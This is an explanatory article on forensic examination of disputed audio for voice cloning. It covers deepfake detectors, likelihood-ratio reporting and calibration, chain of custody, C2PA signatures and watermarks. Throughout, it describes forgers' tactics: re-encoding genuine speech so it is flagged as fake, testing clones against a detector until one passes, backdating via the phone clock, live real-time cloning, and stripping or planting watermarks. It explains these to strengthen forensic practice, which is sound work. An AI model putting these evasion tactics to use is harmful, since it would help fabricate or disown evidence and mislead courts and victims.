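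Detectors that learn from re-encoded speech labelled as fake may also do worse on genuine recordings. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* finds that this training teaches models to associate codec traces with fakes. Cuccovillo's group proposes also training on genuine speech that has been put through the same codecs and is still labelled "natural". Until developers do so routinely, a person who wants to disown a real recording can run a copy through a neural codec and submit that copy for testing, and the detector may classify it as fake. An examiner who has the original recorder can avoid being misled this way.

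### One synthetic sentence in a long recording

A detector that gives one score to a whole recording can miss a partial clone, for the same reason that speaker comparison software can. Xiao and Dang tested this on PartialEdit, a collection of recordings that each contain a short synthetic passage. Their smaller model caught 78.4 per cent of the fakes when it answered in one step, and 99.6 per cent when it first had to write down which seconds were synthetic. On another such collection, their larger model was right on 48.4 per cent of recordings in one step and 97.6 per cent after locating the synthetic passages. The models had been trained on data from both collections, so a new kind of edit may be harder to catch.

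The model processes eight seconds at a time, so it would split a 12-minute call into 90 segments, each with its own chance of a false alarm. *Zero-Shot Temporal Localisation of Audio Deepfakes in Multi-Speaker Conversations* (2026) tested existing detectors on long recordings of this sort. On 40 one-minute excerpts from real meetings, with no synthetic speech, one detector wrongly flagged 1.7 per cent of the audio and another 0.4 per cent. At the higher rate, about 12 seconds of a genuine 12-minute call would be flagged as synthetic. On conversations that did contain fakes, the estimated start and end points of the fakes were off by about 3.5 seconds. A forged sentence may last only two seconds, so an examiner could use the output to decide where to listen and measure, but could not rely on it to identify which words are false.

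Processing is even harder to detect when it affects only part of a recording. When Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues changed the voice quality in only a tenth of a recording, their four-way detector recognised the processing barely better than chance.

Negroni, Salvi and colleagues (2026), in *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes*, take a different approach, which they borrowed from image forensics. Their software compares two pieces of audio and estimates whether they carry the same traces of origin. It works in two stages:

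1. A network learns to name which of several known generators made a piece of synthetic speech. The developers then discard its answers and keep the internal list of numbers from which it worked them out.
2. A second, smaller network receives the lists for two pieces of audio, along with the product of the two, entry by entry, and returns a similarity score between 0 and 1.

Since the software judges only whether two traces match, it does not need earlier examples of the generator's output. It looks for a splice by comparing each segment of a recording with the next. If the scores for five consecutive segments were 0.94, 0.21, 0.25 and 0.92, the third segment would be the one that did not match those on either side. Unlike most other methods of locating false passages, this one does not need to learn from large collections of spliced recordings, which working examiners seldom have.

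Like the older edit tests, this test cannot distinguish a synthetic insertion from a genuine sentence recorded on another phone, and a recording that is entirely cloned should pass it.

Such comparisons may also work less well on poor recordings. Xiao and Dang tested the related task of deciding whether two fakes came from the same generator. The error was 6.2 per cent for new models of a familiar design and 15.0 per cent for new designs. It rose to between 23 and 30 per cent with added noise, echo and compression.

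### Running a detector in a real case

A detector's explanation may help an examiner less than it appears to. VeriSpoof gives reasons for its decision, including the noise level, the loudness, which seconds are synthetic and the probable type of generator. An examiner can measure the noise and loudness independently, but neither shows whether the recording is fake. The decision depends on the list of synthetic seconds, which the developers could check only because they already knew which seconds were synthetic. Nobody knows that in a disputed case.

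The examiner can, however, test how the detector behaves on recordings like the questioned one. Xiao and Dang advise setting the threshold on genuine speech from the same domain. For the Delhi call, this would mean many genuine calls in the same language, on the same phone model and over the same kind of connection, saved by the same app. If the detector flags a third of them, its flag on the questioned call is weak evidence. The laboratory should also clone some voices with several current systems, send the clones through the same phone and app, and count how many the detector misses. Turning the scores into a likelihood ratio is a further step.

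Software can also flag recordings that differ too much from a detector's training speech for it to judge them reliably. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* describes a monitor that checks whether a recording's features fall within the range of that speech and, if they do not, sends the recording for review. For the detectors trained on ASVspoof 5, the monitor cut the share of fakes that passed as genuine by more than 98 per cent. It did not make the detectors more accurate, and it also sent some genuine recordings for review. But a forensic examiner can leave a question open, which a bank's call centre often cannot. Malinka and colleagues recommend that a laboratory without validation data representative of the case report the origin of the speech as inconclusive, whatever the detector's score.

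## How should an examiner state the strength of the evidence?

A laboratory can test its detector on genuine calls and clones like those in a case to measure how often it flags each kind. The court needs to know how strong the evidence from the disputed recording is. A likelihood ratio can express this for whether the speech is synthetic, as well as for who is speaking. To assess whether the speech is synthetic, the examiner divides the probability of the finding if it is synthetic by the probability of the finding if a human spoke. A ratio above 1 supports synthesis, and a ratio below 1 supports human speech.

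ENFSI's *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015) makes the likelihood ratio the basis for evaluating findings in court. The competing hypotheses should come from the circumstances of the case. According to NIST-hosted slides about the guideline, examiners should assess the value of the findings and not give an opinion on the hypotheses. An examiner may therefore say that a result is 19 times as probable if the call is a clone as if it is not, but not that the call is probably a clone.

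### What a flag is worth

Invented figures illustrate the difference between those two statements. If a detector flags 95 per cent of clones and 5 per cent of genuine recordings, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 95 divided by 5, or 19. To get the probability that the recording is a clone, somebody has to multiply 19 by the prior odds, which are the odds of a clone before anyone ran the detector.

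If one call in a hundred is a clone, the prior odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 19 gives odds of 19 to 99, or a probability of about 16 per cent that a flagged call is a clone. Counting gives the same result. Among 10,000 such calls, the detector would flag 95 of the 100 clones and 495 of the 9,900 genuine calls, so most of its flags would be false alarms.

A bank that screens every incoming call may face odds like these or much longer ones, but a court usually doesn't, because people don't dispute recordings at random. If the other evidence makes a clone and a genuine call equally likely, the same flag raises the probability of a clone to 95 per cent. The laboratory does the same work in both situations, but the evidence about motive, call logs and witnesses differs, and an audio examiner has no special ability to weigh that evidence.

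In *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a division of labour in which the examiner supplies the likelihood ratio and the court decides how large it must be, given the prior odds and how bad each kind of mistake would be. With even prior odds, a court that thinks rejecting a genuine recording is ten times as bad as accepting a clone should require a ratio above 10 before treating the recording as fake. If the prior odds that the recording is fake are 1 to 99 and both mistakes are equally bad, it should require a ratio above 99.

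### What a clean result is worth

The same detector would pass 95 per cent of genuine recordings and only 5 per cent of clones, so a clean result would favour human speech by 19 to 1. But published tests have found much worse performance on unfamiliar or degraded speech. If the rates fall to 65 per cent of clones and 20 per cent of genuine recordings, both results lose most of their value:

| Clones flagged | Genuine recordings flagged | Value of a flag | Value of a clean result |
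|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 19 to 1 for synthesis | 19 to 1 for a human |
| 65% | 20% | 3.25 to 1 for synthesis | About 2.3 to 1 for a human |

If a recording is equally likely to be genuine or cloned before testing, a clean result from the weaker detector still leaves a probability of about 30 per cent that it is a clone. An examiner can accurately report "no sign of synthesis found", but the test does not support calling the recording "authentic". The accurate wording is still incomplete, because a reader cannot tell from it whether the test would have caught 95 clones in a hundred or 65.

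A clean result can be even weaker evidence if the forger tested the clone beforehand. As with comparison software, a forger can run successive versions of a clone through a detector and submit one that passes. That detector is then about as likely to give a clean result for the clone as for a genuine call.

Readers may have little chance to ask the examiner what a negative finding means. Cao and Li's study of Chinese judgments found that "no evidence of editing" was the most common conclusion on integrity. They also report in the 2025 IAFPA abstracts that experts testified in only 12 of the 497 cases, so the court had to rely on the written report in the rest.

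### Choosing the hypotheses

"Synthetic" and "human" are too vague to assign probabilities to. In the same volume, Finnian Kelly, Anil Alexander, Anna Bartle and two colleagues from the Canadian police describe two ways to make them precise. In a common-source approach, the hypotheses are that the questioned speech is a deepfake and that it is human, whoever the speaker is. The examiner needs a representative set of real and fake recordings from many people. In a specific-source approach, the hypotheses concern one person. In the Delhi case, they might be that Naresh spoke and that a model imitated him, and the examiner would need genuine recordings of Naresh and clones of his voice.

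The specific-source approach fits a dispute like Delhi's more closely, because some people's genuine speech triggers false alarms more often than other people's. But it needs a lot of material, since with 20 genuine recordings, one extra false alarm changes the measured rate by five percentage points. Kelly and colleagues expect the common-source approach to be the practical choice in most cases. An examiner who uses it should still choose speakers who share the alleged speaker's sex, language, accent and approximate age, and recordings that match the questioned one in device, noise, compression and length.

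An examiner also needs to define what counts as real speech. Sagasti, Kelly and Alexander argue in IAFPA's 2026 abstracts that AI-enhanced speech should count as real if neither the speaker's identity nor the words have changed. They ran 24 genuine recordings through a commercial program that removes echo. In the numerical features that many detectors use, the processed recordings fell between the untouched ones and clones of the same speakers saying the same words. If the questioned call went through such a program, an examiner who tests the detector only on untouched speech will therefore underestimate its false alarms and overstate the strength of a flag as evidence.

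The examiner also seldom knows which system a forger would have used. Suppose a detector flags 5 per cent of genuine calls, 95 per cent of clones from system A and 40 per cent of clones from system B. A flag is 19 times as likely for a clone from A as for a genuine call, and 8 times as likely for a clone from B, so it is respectable evidence of cloning either way. A clean result is 19 times as likely for a genuine call as for a clone from A, but only about 1.6 times as likely as for a clone from B. If the examiner gives the two systems equal weight, the ratio is 13.5 in favour of cloning for a flag and about 2.9 in favour of genuine speech for a clean result. An unknown generator therefore weakens a clean result far more than a flag.

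Equal weights are a guess, and a third system may behave differently from both. Berisha and colleagues argue that no collection of test recordings can cover every combination of generator, codec and device. The examiner can name the systems tested, give the result for each, and say that the ratio applies to those systems.

### Turning a score into a likelihood ratio

A yes-or-no flag discards information, because a score just above the threshold is weaker evidence than one far above it. Calibration converts the score itself into a likelihood ratio. *Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting* (2014) explains that, in speaker recognition, the pairs of recordings from known speakers used to calculate this ratio should resemble the pair in the case. For a detector, single recordings of known origin replace the pairs.

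One simple method assumes that genuine and synthetic recordings each produce a bell-shaped spread of scores, and that both spreads have the same width. If the average score is *m* for synthetic recordings and *h* for human ones, and both have standard deviation *σ*, a recording with score *s* has

log LR = *a* × *s* + *b*, where *a* = (*m* − *h*) / *σ*² and *b* = −*a* × (*m* + *h*) / 2.

The logarithm is natural. Suppose that in clean studio speech, clones average +2, genuine recordings average −2 and the standard deviation is 2. Then *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so a score of 3 gives a log LR of 3 and a likelihood ratio of about 20. If genuine recordings average 0 on telephone calls and nothing else changes, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is −0.5, so the same score gives a log LR of 1 and a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. An examiner who applied the studio calibration to a phone call would overstate the likelihood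 ratio for this score more than sevenfold.

The equal error rate cannot reveal this mistake, because it depends only on the order of the scores. The log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, can, because it penalises a ratio more heavily the more misleading it is. It averages log₂(1 + 1/LR) over the synthetic recordings and log₂(1 + LR) over the genuine ones, then takes the mean of the two averages. A ratio of 100 in favour of synthesis adds a penalty of 0.014 if the recording is a clone and 6.7 if it is genuine. A system that always gives a ratio of 1 has a Cllr of 1, so a system with a higher Cllr is worse than no evidence. *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024) reports that the organisers scored detectors on Cllr as well as on error rates.

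It is hard to get a Cllr below 1. Negroni, Wang and colleagues built five small detectors, each for one known fault of synthetic speech, such as an unnaturally smooth spectrum. They calibrated the set separately with four collections of recordings and tested it on data from the ASVspoof 2019 contest. Three of the collections gave a Cllr above 1. The fourth, which pooled several kinds of fake speech from the same edition of the contest, gave a Cllr of 0.638 at best. With that calibration unchanged, some of the five detectors gave likelihood ratios that favoured synthesis for genuine celebrity speech. The choice of calibration recordings can therefore determine whether a ratio misleads a court.

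Cuccovillo, Aichroth and Köllmer (2024), in *Calibrating neural networks for synthetic speech detection*, calibrate a network by converting its raw scores into likelihood ratios, using a very small set of recordings and no retraining. They tested the method successfully on one leading detector, and it also made the detector more tolerant of unsuitable recordings. This helps a laboratory that can make only fifty test calls. The self-calibrating person-of-interest system from Le Roux and colleagues needs even less calibration material. Using either method does not by itself establish that the ratios are right for a particular recording, such as a 12-minute call in Hindi.

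To show that, the laboratory validates the calibrated system by testing it on further case-like recordings of known origin. These must not have been used for calibration, or the system will look better than it is. The number of test recordings also limits the likelihood ratio an examiner can defend. Alexander and colleagues tested FAUXDIO, the detector that Oxford Wave Research sells to police laboratories, on 780 fakes and 220 genuine recordings. Even if a detector flagged none of 220 genuine recordings, its true false alarm rate could still be about 1.4 per cent, so such a test could not support a ratio much above 70 when the detector flags a recording. Meike de Boer and Willemijn Heeren of Leiden University, who work on speaker comparison, cap their ratios according to dataset size for a similar reason.

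FAUXDIO gives a red, amber or green rating, and the user can change the thresholds between colours. Two laboratories could therefore give the same call different colours from the same score, so a report should state the settings. An examiner should fix the thresholds before running the questioned recording.

### When to report "inconclusive"

Malinka and colleagues turn these requirements into a workflow for laboratories:

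1. Find out whether the questioned recording falls within the conditions for which somebody has validated the detector. These include the language, the recording channel, compression and other processing, length, background noise and, as far as possible, the type of synthesis.
2. If it does, check the detector's performance under the relevant conditions and calibrate any score that will appear in the report.
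3. If it does not, make genuine and synthetic recordings that approximate the case, then validate and calibrate on those. Retraining the detector requires another set of recordings to check the result.
4. If part of the recording may be synthetic, test short segments as well as the whole.
5. If no representative material is available, report the origin as inconclusive.
6. Report the conclusion on origin separately from the likelihood ratio for the speaker's identity.

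An examiner will find the fifth step hardest to explain to a client who can see that the detector returned "98% fake". But without suitable test recordings, nobody knows whether genuine calls of that kind also score 98%. There is a precedent in speaker recognition. *Toward Fail-Safe Speaker Recognition*, by Ferrer, Nandwana and colleagues, describes a system that calibrates each comparison separately and gives no answer when it lacks suitable calibration data.

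Malinka and colleagues did not test their workflow, so there is no evidence yet of how often it gives the right answer. It is also demanding, so a small laboratory may have to report "inconclusive" in most cases, and the court would then have to rely on the other evidence.

The reason for the last step becomes clear if one lists all three accounts of a call like Delhi's. The figures below are invented. They assume a strong voice match from the comparison software and a clean result from the weaker detector described above:

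| Probability of the finding | Naresh spoke | Another man spoke | A model imitated Naresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong voice match | 10% | 0.1% | 8.3% |
| No flag from the detector | 80% | 80% | 35% |
| Both findings | 8% | 0.08% | 2.9% |

The two findings together favour Naresh over another man by 100 to 1, but over a clone by only about 2.8 to 1. If the report gave only the first ratio, the court might think the examiner had ruled out a clone. Kelly and colleagues ask whether an examiner should run the detector first and compare voices afterwards, or combine the two. Running the detector first is risky if a clean result leads the examiner to stop considering a clone, because only the 100 to 1 ratio would then remain.

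### Combining tests that may share their mistakes

The bottom row of that table is the product of the two rows above it, which is correct only if the findings are independent under each hypothesis. They may not be, because a clone good enough to match the voice closely may also pass the detector more often than 35 per cent of the time. In that case, the ratio of 2.8 is too high.

Dependence matters most when an examiner runs several detectors. If two detectors react to the same trace of neural processing, they will tend to flag the same genuine calls, and multiplying their likelihood ratios will overstate the evidence. Suppose a flag from each has a likelihood ratio of 19, which multiplies to 361. If the first flags 5 per cent of genuine calls, the second flags 60 per cent of those, and both flag 92 per cent of clones, then both flag 3 per cent of genuine calls and their combined likelihood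 ratio is about 31. An examiner can correct for this by running both detectors on the same case-like recordings and counting how often both are wrong about the same one.

Negroni, Wang and colleagues added up the log-ratios of their five detectors, which assumes the detectors are independent. This worked better than taking the largest log-ratio or using a network to weight them. The assumption is more reasonable in their case because each detector detects a different fault.

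Joint calibration avoids the assumption by learning from data how much each result adds to the others. *From Scores to Evidence* (2026) used it to combine a detector, a watermark test on a specially marked copy and comparisons with known examples. On 4,080 recordings, the combination had an equal error rate of 8.43 per cent, 3.48 percentage points lower than a fixed averaging rule. A stronger detector used alone had a rate of 6.71 per cent on the same recordings, so adding tests doesn't necessarily give better evidence. However, the detector in the combination was a smaller network, so this comparison doesn't show whether the extra tests would have improved the stronger one.

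Even independent ratios can be multiplied only if they compare the same hypotheses, as Michael Jessen of Germany's federal criminal police points out in the 2025 abstracts. If a phonetician's ratio compares "Naresh spoke" with "a clone of Naresh spoke", and a detector's ratio compares human speech in general with synthetic speech in general, their product has no clear meaning. Jessen proposes a way to state the hypotheses in the same form throughout a case.

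Contextual bias can also make separate tests depend on each other. A phonetician who knows that the detection software has flagged a call may hear an ordinary hesitation as a fault in the synthesis. The phonetic opinion then partly repeats the software's result, and treating the two as independent overstates the evidence. The examiner can avoid this by recording the phonetic findings before anyone runs the software.

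A second examiner can provide a similar check if they work without seeing the first examiner's conclusions. The UK regulator's code requires laboratories to check their work, but no specific guidance covers speech and audio. Bryony Nuttall, Katherine Earnshaw and Richard Rhodes of the Forensic Voice Centre therefore raised open, blind and semi-blind checking for discussion among practitioners at the 2026 conference. Agreement between two examiners gives only limited reassurance, since a good clone can fool both.

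### Should examiners calculate ratios at all?

Sonia Cenceschi, Chiara Meluzzi and Francesco Roberto Dani argued at the same conference that statistically calculated likelihood ratios are inadequate for voice comparison in Italy. Many Italian practitioners, they write, rely on software alone, without systematic phonetic analysis. The software depends on a representative reference population, which examiners can seldom assemble in the time a case allows, because Italian accents vary so much and recordings differ in channel and speaking style. The resulting ratios can be "numerically precise but forensically misleading". Judges may also mistake a ratio for a probability of guilt, the prosecutor's fallacy. In the example above, a judge who did so would put the probability of a clone at 95 per cent instead of 16 per cent.

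They want examiners to express their expert judgment on a calibrated verbal scale, with phrases such as "moderate support", and to be open about the uncertainty. They do not reject the likelihood ratio itself.

Kelly and Alexander give a more favourable view in the same abstracts. They have trained users of their speaker comparison software from laboratories in more than 30 countries and find that the ratio, and especially the equivalent verbal scale, works well in practice. They have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but they concede the central difficulty of finding suitable population data. Cenceschi and colleagues cite research suggesting that Dutch judges, who have longer experience with ratios, may be getting better at understanding them. The two sides are closer than the word "inadequacy" in the Italian paper's title suggests.

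A verbal scale doesn't solve the shortage of data. An expert who writes "moderate support" is also judging how often such a finding would occur under each hypothesis, and without suitable recordings that judgment may be just as wrong and harder to check. Morrison and Enzinger treat empirical validation as a separate subject from the choice of framework, and it can be applied to experts too. A laboratory can give them recordings of known origin and count how often "moderate support" favours the wrong hypothesis.

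The Italian objection is stronger for synthetic speech in one respect, because the population of cloning systems changes within months, much faster than a population of speakers. It is weaker in another, because an examiner who lacks clones can make more, whereas one who lacks recordings of men from a particular Italian valley has to find men to record.

An examiner could answer much of the objection by giving the counts behind a ratio. Suppose a laboratory sends 200 genuine calls and 200 clones from four current systems through the claimed phone, and its detector flags 40 of the genuine calls and 130 of the clones. If the detector does not flag the questioned call, the examiner can report those counts and say that this result is about 2.3 times as probable for a genuine call as for a clone from one of the four systems. The report should add that the figure does not apply to clones from other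 systems, or to a clone that the forger had already tried on the detector.

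## What can custody records, signatures and watermarks establish that sound analysis cannot?

Unlike tests on the sound, evidence from outside it, such as a phone company's call log, mostly doesn't depend on how good the clone is or which system made it. Such evidence can show when a file existed, who held it and sometimes which software produced it. But little of it covers the moment of recording, which is what the parties dispute when one of them alleges cloning.

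### How custody works

A chain of custody is the documented record of who held an item of evidence, when, and what they did to it. Under SWGDE's guidance on forensic audio, the process starts with the recorder's owner, who should switch on any write protection as soon as the recording ends. The collector seals the device in a tamper-evident container labeled with an item number, a case number, the date and the collector's name, and the container is shipped by a trackable method. Some devices lose data when they lose power, so an examiner may have to copy those on the spot.

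To copy a storage device, an examiner needs a write blocker, which is hardware or software that lets a computer read the device but not write to it. The examiner makes a bit-for-bit copy, checks that its hash matches the original's, and works only on the copy. If a recorder's software can only export files in a way that can't be checked by hash, SWGDE suggests making several exports and seeing whether they agree. For a downloaded file, the record should include the web address, download time and hash.

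A hash protects evidence only if the record of the hash is also secure. Anyone with access to both the evidence file and the log could replace the file, compute a new hash and change the log to match. SWGDE therefore wants laboratories to process evidence on systems that unauthorised people cannot access, and SWGIT wants documentation combined with security. Sending the hash to the opposing party on the day of collection is a simple way to add protection.

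### A perfect chain for a fake

Suppose a man says he recorded a threatening call on 3 March, but he made the recording six days later with a voice clone.

| Date | What happened | What the custody record covers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The alleged call | Nothing |
| 9 March | He sets the phone's clock back, plays a clone aloud and records it | Nothing |
| 2 April | Police seal the phone, and an examiner hashes the file | The file existed in this form |
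| 5 April | The laboratory copies the phone | The hash matches |
| 14 October | The other side's expert checks the copy | The hash matches |

Every entry from 2 April onwards is accurate, and none of them covers the month before, when the forgery took place.

An earlier hash shortens that gap. If the man had emailed the file to his lawyer twenty minutes after the alleged call, the copy on the mail server would show that the recording existed by then. He could still have prepared the clone in advance, but not in response to something that happened later in March. For anyone who records a genuine threat, it helps to send the file to somebody immediately.

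### Evidence from the moment of recording

The phone may still hold deleted takes, because a forger who re-records a clone may need several attempts. It may also hold the clone itself, a synthesis app or a receipt from a cloning service. Finding these would be far stronger evidence of forgery than anything in the waveform. Not finding them is weaker evidence that the recording is genuine, because the forger may have prepared the clone on another machine and got the recording right the first time.

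Phone company records usually give the two numbers, start time and duration of a call. If the log shows a three-minute call, a 12-minute recording cannot be a faithful recording of it. If the log shows 12 minutes, the recording is consistent with it, though a forger could have held an innocuous 12-minute call and substituted cloned audio afterwards. In the Delhi case, such a record would bear directly on Naresh's denial that the conversation took place, but would not settle what either party said.

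A cloud backup can help in the same way as the email to the lawyer, if its timestamp comes from the provider's server and not from the phone.

A witness can describe the words as well as the occasion. But some cloning models now run in real time on a laptop, so a forger can speak in a cloned voice during a live call. The call log, the recording and the witness's memory are then all genuine, even though the caller was an impostor. The useful evidence in that case is about the caller's side, including which phone placed the call, where that phone was, and what the alleged caller was doing at the time.

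### Checking a clip against a trusted recording

Sometimes a second recording of the same words exists. The method of Lei, Wonghirundacha and colleagues (2023), in *Audio Cross Verification Using Dual Alignment Likelihood Ratio Test*, covers the easiest version of this situation, in which somebody has cut a short clip from a longer recording that a news agency still holds. It does not look for signs of editing. It checks whether the clip matches its source, in three stages:

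1. Software describes every 10 milliseconds of both recordings with 39 numbers that summarise the spectrum and how it is changing, then slides the clip along the source to find roughly where it came from.
2. It lines the two up twice. The first alignment assumes that nobody tampered with the clip, so the two recordings must run in step throughout. The second lets the software skip parts of either recording, at a penalty, as it would have to if somebody had inserted, deleted or replaced something.
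3. It takes the moments where the two alignments disagree and calculates which hypothesis makes the observed differences more probable.

Lei and colleagues tested this on 10-second clips from 20 people reading scripts aloud. To imitate tampering, they used other speech by the same person from the same recording. These are the equal error rates, in per cent, after compression to 128 kilobits a second:

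| Length of the tampered passage | Insertion | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.1 |
| 0.25 seconds | 0.2 | 0 | 34 |

Insertions and deletions are easy to catch because everything after them is out of step with the source. Cutting "never" from "I never asked him for money" would move the rest of the sentence earlier. Replacing "five" with a "nine" of the same length keeps the timing intact, so the software has to detect the change from a fraction of a second of mismatched sound. The 34 per cent figure may be too pessimistic, since some of the random replacements probably swapped one silence for another.

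Lei and colleagues did not test clones, but their method should also detect a synthetic replacement, however smooth the join, because it compares the recording's sound with the source's. They call it a permanent solution for this reason, which is fair as long as the source is trustworthy. For a completely cloned speech, the software would find no source, but that result is ambiguous because a genuine speech that no news agency recorded would also have no match.

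Recordings from two phones on the same table are harder to compare because the phones pick up different echo and noise. The method's published tests used only compressed copies of a single recording. An examiner could still compare the words, timing and background events by ear and on spectrograms. Agreement would be good evidence against later editing, especially if the phones belong to opposing parties. It would not rule out a clone played aloud in the room, since both phones would have recorded it.

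### Signing a file when it is made

A recorder can also sign its files as it records. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a Linux Foundation body that calls its signed records Content Credentials. A credential lists facts such as which product made the file, when, and whether AI generated or edited it. According to C2PA, it also contains hashes of the file and of these facts. The product signs the whole record with a secret key. Anybody can recompute the hashes and check the signature, and changing a single audio sample makes the check fail. These hashes can date from the moment of recording, unlike a hash in a police log, and nobody can replace them undetected without the key.

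The signer is normally a product, not a person. To sign under the scheme, a company obtains a certificate from an authority on C2PA's trust list. Google (2025) explains that its certificate authorities check that a request comes from a genuine app on a secure device, without learning who is using it. The signature can therefore link a file to a type of app on a type of phone, but it does not identify the user.

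C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes three results a checking tool can return. "Valid" means the record and the file are intact, but the signer may not be on the trust list. "Trusted" means the signer is on the list. "No Content Credentials found" means either that no participating product made the file or that something removed the record later, as re-exporting the file can do.

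Support for audio is uneven. The current version of the C2PA standard, 2.4, covers formats including MP3, WAV and AIFF. AI services already use it for sound, and Hanna (2026) counts nearly 40 Google products in *Introducing Credentio* that attach credentials to generated media, including audio files. Recorders are further behind. Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that Google's Pixel 10 phones sign every photo from the built-in camera app, but the announcement concerns images. Truepic, a provenance company, sells a kit for building apps that capture signed audio. By May 2026, 54 products of all kinds had passed C2PA's conformance tests. In *Bringing C2PA to the desktop*, the forensic software company Magnet Forensics tells examiners to expect C2PA data in only a small fraction of the files they handle.

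C2PA's advice to treat files with missing credentials cautiously is too harsh for audio evidence, because most genuine recordings have none. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, similarly complains that missing credentials alone can count against a file.

### A clone played into a signing recorder

If the man in the timeline had used a recorder that signs its files and takes the time from a trusted source, he could not have backdated the recording, because the credential would show 9 March. This is an advantage over custody records. But if he had played the clone on 3 March, at the time of the alleged call, the credential would be correct in every detail and a checking tool would return "trusted", because the device did record that sound at that time and nobody changed the file afterwards.

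Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) state in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a study by C2PA co-founder Microsoft, that valid provenance does not prove that the content is true. They are also doubtful about signatures from ordinary offline recorders, because an owner with time and skill may be able to get at the signing key. They want the key kept in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of the device's processor. Recent versions of the C2PA standard grade certificates by how secure the signing environment is, so an examiner should report the grade along with the result.

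In RedTech's *Proving what's authentic for the human ear* (2026), Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic and Visar Berisha, who co-wrote the paper on why detectors won't generalise, argue that a camera pointed at a screen leaves visible signs, while audio has no equally reliable cue that the voice came from a loudspeaker. Berisha's company, OriginStory, is developing a microphone that uses a small radar sensor to detect the movement of the speaker's lungs and vocal folds, and ties those signals to the sound. It is meant to catch replayed clones, but the article gives no error rates, and both writers' companies sell products in this field. The sensor would also show only that somebody was speaking, so a human impersonator would pass.

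Signatures can also mislead people into doubting a real recording. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic material look synthetic or synthetic material look authentic. Somebody who wants to disown a real voicemail might run it through an AI tool that signs its output as AI-modified, then circulate that version. An examiner who has the original file can see which version came first.

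### How an audio watermark works

A watermark is a faint signal that a synthesis service hides in the sound itself, so it can survive a conversion that strips a credential. AudioSeal, a freely available system, uses two neural networks trained together. One adds a quiet signal to the finished speech where the speech masks it, and the other classifies each moment of a recording as marked or unmarked. The mark also carries a 16-bit message, a number from 0 to 65,535 that could identify a particular service or model.

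Other systems add the mark during generation. *Hidden in Plain Tokens* (May 2026) describes a method that uses the tokens a speech model predicts before producing a waveform. Usually in such methods, a secret key divides the codebook of possible tokens in half, and the model slightly favours one half. A detector converts the recording back into tokens and counts the favoured ones. Unmarked speech should have about 100 favoured tokens in every 200, and a count of 130 or more would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 times. On one speech model, the paper reports an average p-value (the probability of so strong a result in unmarked speech) of about 5 in 100 trillion, compared with 0.03 for a baseline method.

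Google's SynthID, the best-known commercial watermark, marks the output of Google's own models. SynthID's audio system is closed, unlike AudioSeal, so an examiner depends on Google to run or license the detector. Keeping detectors private makes it harder for a forger to test versions of a clone against them. Young and colleagues suggest that companies give forensic investigators access that the public does not get.

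### How well the marks survive, and how often they appear by mistake

In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni compared openly available systems on 46 clips, 40 of them speech. After MP3 compression at 128 kilobits a second, AudioSeal's main version kept 99.7 per cent of its message bits, and the whole message was intact in 97.8 per cent of cases. It also survived conversion to 8,000 samples a second, the rate of a traditional telephone line. The message recovered from AudioSeal's streaming version after this conversion was no more accurate than random guessing, because that version puts most of its signal between about 4,000 and 6,000 Hz, which a telephone line removes.

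Neural codecs and noise removers do much more damage. *CRAW* (2026) finds that marks added after synthesis fail almost completely under them, and notes that voice calls and online platforms routinely process speech this way. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) finds that training a watermark to survive one neural codec does not reliably protect it from another, although training on two recent codecs together helped with unfamiliar ones. *NeuMark* (2026) instead hides the mark in the representation that such codecs preserve. All three papers propose improvements, which gives the researchers an interest in showing the weakness of earlier systems, but they agree about what the weakness is. Young and colleagues also cite work that deliberately strips marks almost perfectly with little loss of sound quality.

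False alarms are rarer, but nobody has measured them well enough for a court. In the benchmark, AudioSeal's detector found no watermark in any of the 46 unmarked clips. With so few clips, its true false alarm rate could be as high as 7.7 per cent. At that rate, a detected mark would support a likelihood ratio of only about 13. Kazempourradi and colleagues calculate that showing a rate below one in a thousand would take 3,688 unmarked clips with no false alarms. Another system, Perth, wrongly detected a mark in 4.3 per cent of its trials on unmarked audio, all of them on two clips.

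A watermark's message can strengthen the finding that a recording is marked. If a service's records show that its marks carry one particular 16-bit number, and the recording contains that number, about one unmarked recording in 65,536 would match by chance. This assumes that unmarked sound produces random bits, which an examiner should check on genuine recordings from the same phone.

The benchmark counted a clip as watermarked if at least 80 per cent of it appeared to be watermarked. That rule would miss one synthetic sentence in a long call, so the examiner should check the result for each moment as well as the overall result.

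### Why a missing mark means so little

A detected watermark is much stronger evidence of a clone than a missing one is of a genuine recording, as some invented figures show. Suppose that half of all clones come from services that add a mark, and that four in five of those marks survive until the recording reaches a laboratory. The detector finds a mark in 40 per cent of clones. If it wrongly finds one in a thousand genuine recordings, a detected mark favours a clone by 400 to 1. A missing mark is expected in 99.9 per cent of genuine recordings and 60 per cent of clones, so it favours a genuine recording by less than 2 to 1. If the forger chose a tool that adds no mark, as a careful forger would, a missing mark favours neither.

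The figure of 400 holds only if nobody planted the mark. AudioSeal's code is public, so anyone can add its mark to a genuine recording. An examiner who finds a mark, or a label in the file's metadata, should ask the service whether it generated the speech. A service may also keep fingerprints, which are short codes computed from each file it has generated and need no hidden signal in the audio. When Kazempourradi and colleagues put marked audio through harsher changes, including a simulated re-recording, fingerprints identified more of the copies than the watermark did.

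### The European marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form so that it can be detected as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The Act does not specify a technique or a minimum detection rate.

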